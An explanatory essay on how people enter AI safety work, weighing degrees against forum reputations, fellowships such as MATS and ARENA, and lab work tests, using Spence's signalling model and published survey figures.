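# Credentials, dropouts and non-degree routes into AI safety work

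## What a degree tells an employer

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it pursues aims its makers never intended. It became a profession only recently. *AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 300 people worked on the technical side in 2022, with a range from 76 to 536. By 2025 the number had roughly doubled. Many of these people hold degrees from elite universities. Others entered the field through forum posts, code or a research programme lasting a few months. Employers therefore have several kinds of evidence to weigh. The most familiar is the credential, a formal certificate of training that its holder can take from one employer to the next.

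### The work and the employers

Most technical AI safety work is empirical. Researchers run experiments on existing models, for instance to test whether a model has a dangerous capability or to trace why it produces the answers it does (interpretability). A smaller group works on theory, proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks about systems that mostly do not exist yet. AI safety also includes governance, the work on laws, standards and company policies.

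Four kinds of employer hire people to do AI safety work. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, have their own safety teams. Non-profits include METR, which assesses whether advanced models could cause catastrophes, and the Center for AI Safety. Governments have set up technical bodies, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute. Universities host research groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and others at MIT and Cambridge.

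The boundaries of AI safety research are unclear. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) represents the field with a list of sources that includes Meta, Google DeepMind, small institutes and the safety papers of NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference. A good deal of relevant academic work isn't labelled "safety".

A research scientist traditionally chooses the questions, and a research engineer builds and runs the experiments that answer them, though some labs blur the two roles. 80,000 Hours draws a similar line between research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and contributors, who carry out the research. Leads need to judge which problems are worth the time, while contributors in empirical work need to be very good programmers. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, although a contributor can also grow into the role.

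Employers sometimes set a concrete bar for engineers without mentioning a degree. Google DeepMind's safety team once said, as a rough test, that someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests would probably get an interview. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk immediately to anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library in a few weeks.

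### Training, signal and licence

A degree does three separate jobs, and people who argue about degrees often slide from one to another.

A degree is training, because several years of study teach a person to do things they couldn't do before. It is also a signal, because it gives an employer evidence about an ability they can't observe directly. Sometimes it is a licence, because a law or administrative rule requires the certificate regardless of the holder's ability, as with certain visas and public-sector posts.

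Most arguments about degrees in AI safety depend on whether the speaker means the degree as training, as a signal to employers or as a licence. Someone who skips the training has to learn the material elsewhere. Someone who lacks the signal can make up for it with better evidence, if an employer is willing to look. Neither skill nor evidence can replace a required licence unless the rule allows an exception. When a lab advertises a job with no degree requirement, it has waived the licence and perhaps given the signal less weight, but applicants still need to know the material, such as linear algebra.

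### Spence's signalling model

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard account of how a degree can work as a signal. It compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage before finding out what the worker can do. The employer can still observe some of the applicant's traits, and the applicant can choose to acquire some of these, above all schooling, at a cost.

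Spence's example has two types of worker, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. A type I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a type II worker is worth 2. Both can acquire education, which in this example teaches nothing useful for the job. Each unit of education costs a type I worker 1 and the abler type II worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money.

Now let the employer believe that anyone with at least *y\** units of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pay accordingly. Nobody will stop partway to *y\**, since that costs something and earns nothing, and nobody will go beyond it. Each worker has just two options to compare:

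- A type I worker who meets the requirement keeps 2 − *y\**, against 1 for not bothering. It isn't worth it if *y\** is above 1.
- A type II worker who meets it keeps 2 − *y\**/2, against the same 1. It is worth it as long as *y\** is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the types perfectly. The employer's belief comes true, and later experience gives no reason to revise it. With the requirement at 1.5 the sums look like this:

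| Worker | Worth to employer | Cost of 1.5 units | Keeps with the degree | Keeps without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Type II | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

The sorting works, but it can be wasteful. A requirement of 1.1 sorts workers exactly as well as one of 1.9, so able workers gain nothing from the extra 0.8. If the two types are equally common, an employer with no signal would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both types would be better off than under any requirement that separates them. Able workers gain from a requirement only when they are scarce. If four workers in five are type I, the average wage is 1.2, and a type II worker who keeps 1.25 after meeting the 1.5 requirement comes out slightly ahead.

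An education requirement can also persist without distinguishing between applicants. Suppose the two types are equally common, and the employer believes that people with less than 0.4 units of education are all type I, while those with 0.4 or more are the usual mixture. The employer then pays 1.5 to people with at least 0.4 units and 1 to everyone else, so everybody gets 0.4 units and the employer learns nothing. Spence concluded that stable job prerequisites can exist that "convey no information by virtue of their existence". The employer never finds out whether its belief about people with less education is wrong, because it never hires any. Any organisation that filters applications by degree runs a similar risk, because it collects no evidence about the people it screens out.

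The model also assumes that a signal is easier to get for people who are better at the job in question. Otherwise, it doesn't separate them from other candidates. Spence pointed out that how hard a signal is to get may depend on one kind of ability and be unrelated to another, so the same certificate can be informative for one job and useless for the next. A degree that is easier to get for people who do well in exams is good evidence of ability at exam-like work, but it is much less clear how well it predicts the ability to choose a good research question.

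### Education also teaches

An obvious objection to Spence's example is that education teaches useful skills, which economists call human capital. On this view, which goes back to Gary Becker in the 1960s, graduates earn more because they can do more. Spence allowed for this, since signalling can work even when education is useful. The case for human capital looks fairly strong in AI safety. Quantitative degrees cover the calculus, linear algebra and statistics used in machine learning, and 80,000 Hours considers the main benefit of a PhD to be practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda.

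The two accounts are hard to separate with data because both predict that graduates earn more. The people who finish degrees might also have earned more anyway, a problem economists call ability bias.

If a degree is mainly a signal, its value should shrink as the employer watches the person work. Several economists have used this prediction to estimate how much of the return to education is signalling. *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2021) applied it to a Norwegian school reform and attributed about 70 percent of the private return to education to higher productivity and 30 percent to signalling. Employers learned quickly, so the signalling part faded with experience.

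Kaymak (2025), in *Quantifying the Signaling Role of Education*, compared occupations by how quickly employers learn a worker's ability. In some jobs ability shows at the interview or soon afterwards, so a degree has little left to signal, while in others it stays hidden for years. From how ability and schooling vary across these occupations, Kaymak estimated that signalling accounts for 23 percent of the return to schooling and human capital for 77 percent. High-ability workers were drawn to occupations where employers learned their ability early, partly during recruitment.

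A recent study points the other way. Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2025), in *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?*, used the pay and schooling histories of a panel of Americans to estimate each person's underlying abilities, without relying on test scores. They attributed 47 percent of the apparent return to schooling to ability bias, 39 percent to the signal of a completed diploma and 14 percent to human capital. Almost all of the signalling came from the college degree.

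This method attributes the jump in pay at graduation to signalling. Critics of earlier work on such jumps have fairly objected that people who finish may have learned more from the same years than people who drop out. Modelling ability deals with part of that problem, but probably not all of it. The study also relies heavily on people who had jobs before their final degree, who may differ from students who go straight through.

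The cleanest design compares people who are almost identical except for the credential. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compares American workers who barely passed or barely failed an exam required for the diploma. The two groups know about the same amount, so any gap in pay should come from the diploma itself. The working-paper version (Martorell and Clark, 2010) found little effect on earnings in Florida and Texas and could rule out a signalling value above five or six percent. That fits the minor role of the high school diploma in the later study, but it doesn't tell us about the value of a college degree.

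Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, argued that such studies can reject both pure theories but can never determine how much each contributes. One example is a leading Colombian economics and business programme that cut its required coursework, after which its graduates' early earnings changed markedly. The same kind of student now knew less, which may have made the graduates worse at their jobs, as human capital theory would predict. But top employers in the region also set applicants written exams on the material the programme had dropped, so the missing knowledge may only have made the graduates worse at the exam.

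Huntington-Klein is probably right that there is no single correct percentage. The estimates disagree too much, and they measure slightly different things. They also come from the wages of broad populations, so none measures how well a degree identifies good AI safety researchers. But Kaymak's mechanism does carry over to AI safety hiring. A degree is worth least as a signal when the employer can see ability some other way.

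### A field with no degree of its own

Employers in AI safety were badly placed to rely on degrees as a signal. In Spence's model, employers learn what a certificate indicates by hiring many people with and without it and seeing how they turn out. A field of a few hundred people has hardly any such experience. For most of the field's history, there was also no degree in AI safety. 80,000 Hours warned readers that "there probably aren't (yet) university courses you can take" and sent them to podcasts, online curricula and self-study. A degree in mathematics or computer science could show general ability and some of the necessary training, but not whether its holder had thought about the problems AI safety researchers work on.

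Experienced people might have filled the gap by judging newcomers themselves, but there were few of them, and a shortage of managers still made jobs hard to get. Researchers in the field also disagree so sharply about which approaches have any chance of working that almost any project will seem useless to some colleague. Employers can trust an examiner's mark because other examiners would give roughly the same one, but AI safety had no such agreement.

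Demand for people still kept growing. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) treats access to technical talent as the bottleneck for the whole field, and describes the several hundred scholars who have gone through MATS, a mentored research fellowship, as a small number for the task. To find out whether IT consulting firms could supply more researchers, the study estimates from LinkedIn résumés how many potential researchers they employ, then tests the firms' abilities in a work trial lasting several days. AI safety employers had the same problem with each applicant. They needed signals that capable people could produce easily, that were hard to fake, and that a few busy senior staff could assess.

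### Timelines

In AI safety, unlike in other fields, people's timelines also affect what a degree is worth. Timelines are personal forecasts of how soon AI will match or exceed human experts, and they depend on the milestone a person has in mind.

Some AI timelines are now very short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Not long before, the member of the group who expected it soonest had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

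Other groups have tended to expect slower progress, and recently they have been wrong more often. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

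Spence counted time as part of the cost of a signal, so a four-year degree costs more to someone who expects human research to matter for only a few more years. Suppose this doubles the cost of education for everyone, to 2 per unit for type I and 1 for type II. The education requirement that separates the two types would then have to lie between 0.5 and 1. If employers kept the old requirement of 1.5, a type II worker would net 0.5 with the degree and 1 without it, and so would not get one. An employer who still took a missing degree as a sign of low ability would be turning down workers with a productivity of 2.

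## Which degrees people in AI safety hold

Most people who work in AI safety have a degree, even though employers had good reasons not to rely on one. Nobody seems to have taken a census of the field, so the exact share is hard to determine. The closest thing to a census is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, people who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Nearly all of them were recruited through posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. None of the survey's seven headline findings concerns education. Most respondents were under 30, though, which affects how to read every other figure on degrees, because someone without a PhD at 25 may well have one at 30.

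The evidence on degrees comes instead from one frontier lab, a few small non-profits and two training programmes.

### Anthropic's technical staff

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which writes on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no machine-learning experience before they joined, and "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". Anthropic gives no date for these proportions, so they may not reflect its latest hiring.

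This careers page is recruitment material that encourages people who might otherwise rule themselves out. It gives no number for "plenty", and in a large company even two percent of the staff would be plenty of people.

An older, more detailed head count comes from a comment by an Anthropic employee under *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an interview study. The employee had looked into the backgrounds of 24 of the company's early technical staff. Twelve had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None was in machine learning, but Anthropic had hired two people with machine learning PhDs by the time of the comment. Among the other twelve, computer science graduates were the largest group, and the rest had mostly studied physics, mathematics, engineering or biology. One person had a GED, the American certificate for people who didn't finish high school.

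All twelve PhDs in the early head count were in subjects other than machine learning, so the PhDs and engineers on the careers page do not divide neatly into people who knew machine learning and people who had to learn it on the job. A physics doctorate teaches mathematics, programming and how to run an experiment, but usually not how to train a language model. Anthropic was probably treating these degrees at least partly as a signal of general research ability.

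Another commenter used staff pages and LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of researchers at three AI safety non-profits had at least started a PhD. It was one in eight at Redwood Research, five in eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and half at the Alignment Research Center. The commenter warned that the shares at these organisations might be unusually low. The samples are also very small and several years old, so they mainly show that employers differed a lot.

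All these shares combine different jobs. Most research leads have a PhD, so the share among them can be much higher even when the technical staff as a whole is evenly split.

### Fellows and trainees

MATS, a mentored research fellowship, has published more about its participants' education than most employers have about their staff. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that 88 percent of the 60 scholars in summer 2023 had at least a bachelor's degree and 13 percent had a PhD. Another 10 percent were partway through a PhD, so 77 percent neither had one nor were working towards one.

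In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40 percent of respondents, a master's for 40 percent and a PhD for 20 percent. MATS (2026) cautioned that a later alumni survey was opt-in and leaned towards engaged and successful people, and the 2024 survey probably had the same slant.

The 2024 figures also add up to 100 percent, so they include no one without a degree. Yet about seven of the summer 2023 scholars had no bachelor's degree when they took part. Some had presumably graduated by the time of the survey, and others may not have answered it.

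The most recent cohort figures come from ARENA, a five-week London course that teaches machine-learning skills for safety research. ARENA reported that 12 of the 26 people who completed its May–June 2026 course held or were pursuing a PhD, eight a master's and six a bachelor's. It called this its most academically senior cohort so far. Earlier cohorts had leaned towards mid-career software engineers, while many of the 2026 participants were academics hoping to move into AI safety from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

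### "No PhD" and "no degree"

Many AI safety researchers have no PhD, but very few have no degree at all. People often talk about these two groups as if they were one.

In the summer 2023 MATS cohort, 87 percent of scholars had no PhD and 12 percent had no bachelor's degree. Rocket and colleagues reported that 30 percent of the cohort were students, including 20 percent who were master's or PhD students. The other 10 percent were probably undergraduates, which would leave one or two of the 60 scholars who neither had a bachelor's degree nor were studying for one. In the next cohort, two of 63 scholars (3 percent) had no college education. At ARENA in 2026, all 26 participants either held a degree or were studying for one.

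The pool of applicants looks much the same. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* breaks down five rounds of applications, the last of them for summer 2026:

| Cohort | Applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% |
| 7 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% |
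| 10 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% |

The shares in the last row add up to only 75 percent, so MATS has no education level for about a quarter of those applicants. The apparent drop in doctoral applicants from 28 to 8 percent is probably mostly due to missing data. In the four complete cohorts, the doctoral share rose from 20 to 28 percent and the bachelor's share fell from 44 to 35 percent, whereas MATS interpreted the table as a slow shift towards applicants with fewer formal credentials.

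In those four cohorts, roughly 100 of about 4,800 applicants, or about 2 percent, had no college education. The number without a degree could be somewhat higher, since someone who left university after two years doesn't fit neatly into any of the four levels. By comparison, only 42.8 percent of Americans aged 25 to 39 had at least a bachelor's degree in 2024, according to US Census Bureau figures in HispanicAd's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2025). MATS applicants come from many countries and the categories don't match exactly, but these differences can't explain such a large gap. People without degrees are already rare in AI safety before any employer rejects them.

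### Some people who did it

The eleven researchers in *How to become an AI safety researcher* had all studied a scientific or technical subject at college. Three had dropped out of PhD programmes, and almost all the others had finished a PhD or were working on one.

William Saunders, one of the three, had a computer science degree and a master's, and had spent a year and a half at Google learning machine learning. Saunders then did a summer programme at MIRI and an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Saunders started a PhD in machine learning but left before writing a thesis. After that, Saunders worked on alignment methods at Ought and then joined OpenAI's alignment team.

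Justin Shovelain began reading about the risks of AI in about 2003, on a mailing list where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed them, and chose university courses in computer science, mathematics and physics with those risks in mind. Shovelain began a PhD, contacted the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), joined its fellows programme and gave up the PhD. Shovelain later co-founded the research organisation Convergence.

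John Wentworth worked as a data scientist for five years after college and developed a private interest in agency, meaning what it is for something to have goals and act on them. In 2018 Wentworth quit a startup job and attended MIRI's summer fellowship. That autumn the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid Wentworth to work on AI safety independently. Five years later, Wentworth was a MATS mentor.

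Ondrej Bajgar took an unusual route to a PhD at Oxford, starting it after a mathematics degree, a machine-learning job at IBM, and then two years as a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute.

All four had at least one degree or several years of university, so none was an outsider in the sense the word "dropout" suggests. Anyone who leaves a PhD has already passed competitive admissions. Saunders, Shovelain and Wentworth also went through a short programme run by people already in the field, a route that later grew into fellowships such as MATS. Wentworth's first funder was a grantmaker, which can support someone without hiring them.

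Two of the most famous people in AI safety, Yudkowsky and Chris Olah, have no degree, and both helped to found the organisations they are best known for. Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college and co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, so he did not need to be hired to start work on AI safety. Olah left university without a degree and became known for clear online essays about neural networks before joining Google's AI research group and later co-founding Anthropic. Neel Nanda, another MATS mentor in summer 2023, has a mathematics degree from Cambridge but no PhD. He did several research internships, worked at Anthropic with Olah and went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

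### The missing denominator

These careers, even Olah's alone, show that someone without a degree can do important AI safety research. They are very weak evidence of the odds of success, because people who tried the same thing and failed don't appear in interview studies or on staff pages. The interview study's introduction warns readers about this survivorship bias.

Staff figures have the same problem. They give the share of hired people who lack a PhD, while a newcomer wants to know the share of people without a PhD who get hired. To get from one to the other, you need to know how many people of each kind applied. Suppose an employer has 100 staff and exactly half of them have PhDs. The table uses made-up applicant numbers:

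| Applicants with a PhD | Applicants without | Hired with a PhD | Hired without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 2.5% | 10% |

All three employers could truthfully write "about half our staff have PhDs" on their careers pages. But an applicant without a PhD is a tenth as likely to be hired as one with a PhD at the second employer, and four times as likely at the third. Anthropic doesn't give the applicant numbers, with and without PhDs, that would show which row it resembles.

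MATS comes closer to having a denominator because it has published figures for applicants as well as scholars, but they come from different cohorts. In summer 2023, 23 percent of scholars had or were pursuing a PhD, and 37 percent had a bachelor's degree or less. Among applicants to cohort 6, a year later, the shares were 20 and 46 percent. If the summer 2023 applicants had a similar mix of degrees, those with or pursuing a PhD were about 1.4 times as likely to get in as those with a bachelor's or less. This modest advantage is based on about 14 scholars with or pursuing PhDs, so it could easily be due to chance.

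The numbers are too small to show how the chances of people who never went to college compared with those of other applicants. They made up about 2 percent of applicants, so one or two would be expected in a cohort of 63 if they did as well as everyone else, and two got in. The result would have looked much the same if their real chances had been half the average or double it.

Even a reliable admission rate would leave out people who studied alone for a year and never applied. It also wouldn't show how much the degree contributed. People without a degree may apply only if they have unusually strong work to show, in which case their success rate would overstate the chances of a typical person without one.

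Another problem with copying a successful person's path is that some of the steps may have had nothing to do with the success. One reader of the interview study, a chief technology officer for hire, said that lots of people ask how to get into that line of work. The reader got there through years of embedded programming, writing the software that runs inside devices, and wouldn't recommend it to anyone.

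## Forum posts and public work as a reputation

Chris Olah had no degree to show an employer, but anyone could read his online essays and judge how well he understood neural networks. Much of AI safety came to work this way. Researchers posted ideas on public forums and argued about them in the comments, and people who had never met them formed opinions of their ability.

### Why the field wrote on forums

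The habit began outside universities. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky and others started a group blog about reasoning well. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, which MIRI owned, and it drew many readers interested in both rationality and AI. MIRI's staff didn't need journal articles to keep their jobs, so they lost little by posting their work online instead.

Specialist forums followed. According to the EA Forum Wiki, the Agent Foundations Forum posted a welcome to new contributors in 2015, and the AI Alignment Forum, built by the LessWrong team, launched in October 2018. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) explains that its founders preferred a forum to a journal because the field had not yet settled on its methods and a forum offered immediate publication, easy linking and ratings from many readers. The FAQ compares these ratings to peer review.

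The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, complained in 2026 that traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature, and that machine-learning conferences give too much weight to short-term gains in capability. They were arguing for their own journal, so they had a reason to stress the faults of existing ones.

### Who may post and how votes count

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators check a new user's first post or comment and may reject it. Readers then vote posts and comments up or down, and the vote total is called karma. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written.

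A reader can cast a normal vote or a strong one, and strong votes are worth more the more karma the reader has. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* gives the full scale, which includes these steps:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A score of 30 could come from thirty newcomers or from three people with 25,000 karma, whose strong votes are worth 10 each. The site also adds an author's own strong vote to each new post, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 and a newcomer's starts at 1.

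The moderators use this weighting because they think people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. One user recalled that the designers also wanted to stop waves of new members from swamping the site. The drawback is that people the community already likes have the most influence over who else gains a good reputation there.

### Getting into the Alignment Forum

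The Alignment Forum is much more selective. In 2021 it had about 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to get in, and administrators usually offered membership only after several members were excited by someone's work. An administrator wrote in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that they planned to go through a person's comments and ask "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to say what made a comment insightful.

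Everyone else can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the piece, or submit it to the forum directly. A direct submission appears on LessWrong at once, and the forum's reviewers decide within three days whether to accept it. It counts in a piece's favour if several members are already discussing it.

Comments from established researchers are the closest the forums come to peer review. Anyone can read the criticism and see whether the author answered it, while a journal referee's report usually stays private. But no one has to comment. The Alignment Journal's founders called forum feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and thought that only the most popular work tended to get deep expert review.

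Some people have also objected to how the forum chooses members. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher said the moderators had refused a membership request after a long and opaque process. The researcher had just co-written a forum post summarising 70 papers, but couldn't reply to comments on it. The forum's FAQ allows authors to reply to comments on their own promoted posts.

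### What employers look for in the record

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running AI safety organisations, who strongly urged applicants to work in public by showing projects, writing blogs, posts and comments, and making videos. Employers want to know that a person can do the work and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable".

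A forum record is unusually good evidence of whether someone is reasonable. A hiring manager can see how they dealt with a serious objection, whether they changed their mind, and which established researchers replied to them. A grantmaker may need this evidence even more, because an independent researcher often has no supervisor to ask for a reference. Total karma is much less informative, because a user can collect 2,000 points from ten careful technical posts or from several hundred short comments.

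Public writing still counts for less than a good reference. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews "or even publications". This fits with Barnes's survey if public writing helps mainly by introducing writers to people who can later vouch for them. Neither study compared forum posts with papers, so we don't know how employers weigh one against the other.

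The field is small enough for such acquaintance to matter. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (Hobbhahn, 2023) describes applying for safety jobs and later running hiring for Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Hobbhahn was rejected several times and often knew the person who got the job instead. Hobbhahn judged the process "fairly meritocratic overall", with some luck and some advantage for the well connected. Hobbhahn's success may have encouraged this view, though the rejections may have tempered it.

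### Two careers built on public writing

It is hard to show that a particular post led to a particular job or grant, because employers rarely publish their reasons. Olah is probably the clearest case, because nothing else seems likely to have mattered as much to Google as his essays.

Steven Byrnes applies neuroscience to alignment. In a 2023 discussion, Byrnes reported two years of full-time alignment work without a peer-reviewed paper on it, and no immediate plans to write one. Whoever funded the work evidently didn't require papers. Byrnes was confident that far more neuroscientists knew these ideas than would have if the same hours had gone into journal articles. But Byrnes already had a PhD, so this case doesn't show that posts can replace one.

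LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication among MATS alumni in 2024, at 45 percent, but the only alumnus who credited a job directly to a piece of writing cited a workshop paper.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the signal

By Spence's standard, a good post about alignment should be a better signal than most degrees, because it is easier to write for people who have the understanding the job requires. Posting is free and doesn't require admission to a program, and an employer can read several thousand words of someone's reasoning.

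But voters may reward agreement as well as ability. The Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, has a similar voting system. One user argued in *Revisiting the karma system* that the most active users are also the most committed to the movement, so giving them extra votes increases groupthink. A commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was alarmed that insiders could have up to 16 times an outsider's voting power.

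In 2022 LessWrong added separate agree and disagree votes on comments, so a reader can reward a well-argued comment while rejecting its conclusion. This only partly separates quality from agreement, because the site's FAQ describes the feature only for comments, and most of the long arguments are in posts. An employer that shares the community's views may not mind if karma reflects agreement, because it wants people who care about the same risks. In that case karma partly measures fit, and the employer shouldn't mistake it for research ability.

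Writing also takes time, usually unpaid. A strong engineer with two children and a full-time job may find it harder to fit in a long post than a weaker student with a free summer, so a forum reputation may partly reflect how much free time someone has.

### Posts or papers

Forum writing also means little to many people outside the community. Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, described urging safety researchers outside academia to publish in machine-learning venues. They replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger thought they were losing the chance to reach strangers with useful expertise, just as machine-learning researchers were beginning to take AI risk seriously. He suggested that funders make their grants conditional on "legible outputs".

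He also offered what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing protects a researcher from competition because newcomers have to come to that researcher and more skilled people are less likely to come along and do the work better. Others found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post and a researcher who only posts online is more exposed to having ideas taken without credit.

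Several commenters agreed with Krueger, based on their own experience. One, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine-learning research, often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand than academic papers. Another had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who assumed there was a reason they'd never heard of the author.

Byrnes made the best case for posting. He argued that preparing conference papers could halve the research some people get done, and that the loss would be larger if writing for conferences changed what they worked on. In his view, academics who care about AI risk will bring good ideas into machine learning anyway, and academic incentives also do harm, such as tempting researchers to chase fashionable topics or split one result into several papers.

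David Manheim, who writes for both forums and journals, replied that this compares the wrong costs and benefits. Most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own will publish too little. Manheim also thought it easy to mistake forum work for progress when a referee would quickly see that it repeats earlier research or isn't fully thought through. "You have a PhD, but many others don't", Manheim told Byrnes, adding that people who never write a paper don't learn how, and that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without a more legible record.

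Byrnes is probably right about established researchers who already have an audience, but Manheim's argument is stronger for newcomers without a PhD. Although they can join the forums without a degree, the reputation they earn there counts mostly with forum readers, and they have no doctorate to show anyone else.

Manheim's compromise was to start with preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Even this takes work. Manheim had helped turn two pieces of forum research into preprints and had to rewrite and expand both heavily.

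The Alignment Journal now offers another route. It intends to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. In September 2026 it was taking submissions from invited authors and planned to open them to everyone in October. The journal normally requires a version on a standard preprint server, so a forum post alone is not enough, and it rejects position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Some of its senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, list their forum profiles next to their Google Scholar pages.

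### Text written by AI

A post is evidence about its author only if the author did the thinking. In 2025 LessWrong barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. It required established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that these rules had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

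In early 2026 LessWrong replaced its rule on AI writing. Authors must now put AI output in a labelled block that names the model, including any of their own text that a model has substantially edited. They may still use AI for light edits, code and research as long as they write the words themselves. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI detector, and it now applies this check to established users as well as new ones.

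The moderators reasoned that readers take a post as a statement of what its author believes. Authors shouldn't discover, when asked to defend a sentence, that a model wrote it and that they don't really agree with it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the rule would have forced him to label several widely read posts as AI-written, and that readers would take the label as a sign of low quality. He often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style and then edits the result. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and had scored 0.0 on the detector. But they didn't trust authors in general to judge their own posts, since even users with high karma often got it wrong. One moderator wanted a stricter policy that would present AI text more like a quotation.

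The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, provided they take responsibility for the result. That policy suits a journal, because a theorem is equally true whoever wrote it up. It suits forum posts less well when employers read them to learn about the writer.

Fluent prose was always an imperfect guide to ability, and AI has made it less reliable. A LessWrong user who asked how the 2025 policy would apply had left two comments in the same discussion. The one written with help from Anthropic's model Claude got 13 upvotes, and the unaided one got 1. Two comments prove very little, but the user said Claude turned their thoughts into "normal speak".

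Spence's example shows why writing becomes a weaker signal when it takes less effort. Suppose AI cuts the effort per unit of writing tenfold for both types of worker, to 0.1 for type I and 0.05 for type II. The requirement that separates them would rise from between 1 and 2 units to between 10 and 20, and employers would have to read ten times as much to learn the same thing. If AI made writing take the same effort for everyone, no requirement would separate them. An employer can still ask the author to defend the post in a live conversation, which is much harder for someone who left the thinking to a model.

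## Work tests and degree-blind hiring at frontier labs

Work-sample tests, hiring exercises that copy part of the job, let employers watch applicants work when they can't tell who did the thinking behind a forum post. Frontier labs run these tests live or as take-homes that applicants complete alone. Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it", and OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes the company as "not credential-driven". But the labs normally look at applicants' CVs, most of which list a degree, before testing anyone.

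### From application to offer

OpenAI's hiring process has five stages. Recruiters first review the résumé, usually within a week. A recruiter or hiring manager then calls the applicants who look like a fit, and OpenAI tells them to be ready to discuss their "work and academic experience". Next comes a skills assessment, which may be a take-home project, a technical test or writing code with an interviewer. Finalists interview for four to six hours with four to six people over one or two days. Before making an offer, the recruiter may ask for references.

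Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, which works on severe risks from future AI systems, follows a similar sequence. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) encouraged applicants to add a note to their CV, with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to join. The team reads these, then holds a short screening interview that deliberately leaves out LeetCode problems, the algorithm puzzles programmers practise for interviews. Fairly few people go on to about four remote interviews, and very few reach the last round, which matches them with a team. The whole process usually takes at least two months.

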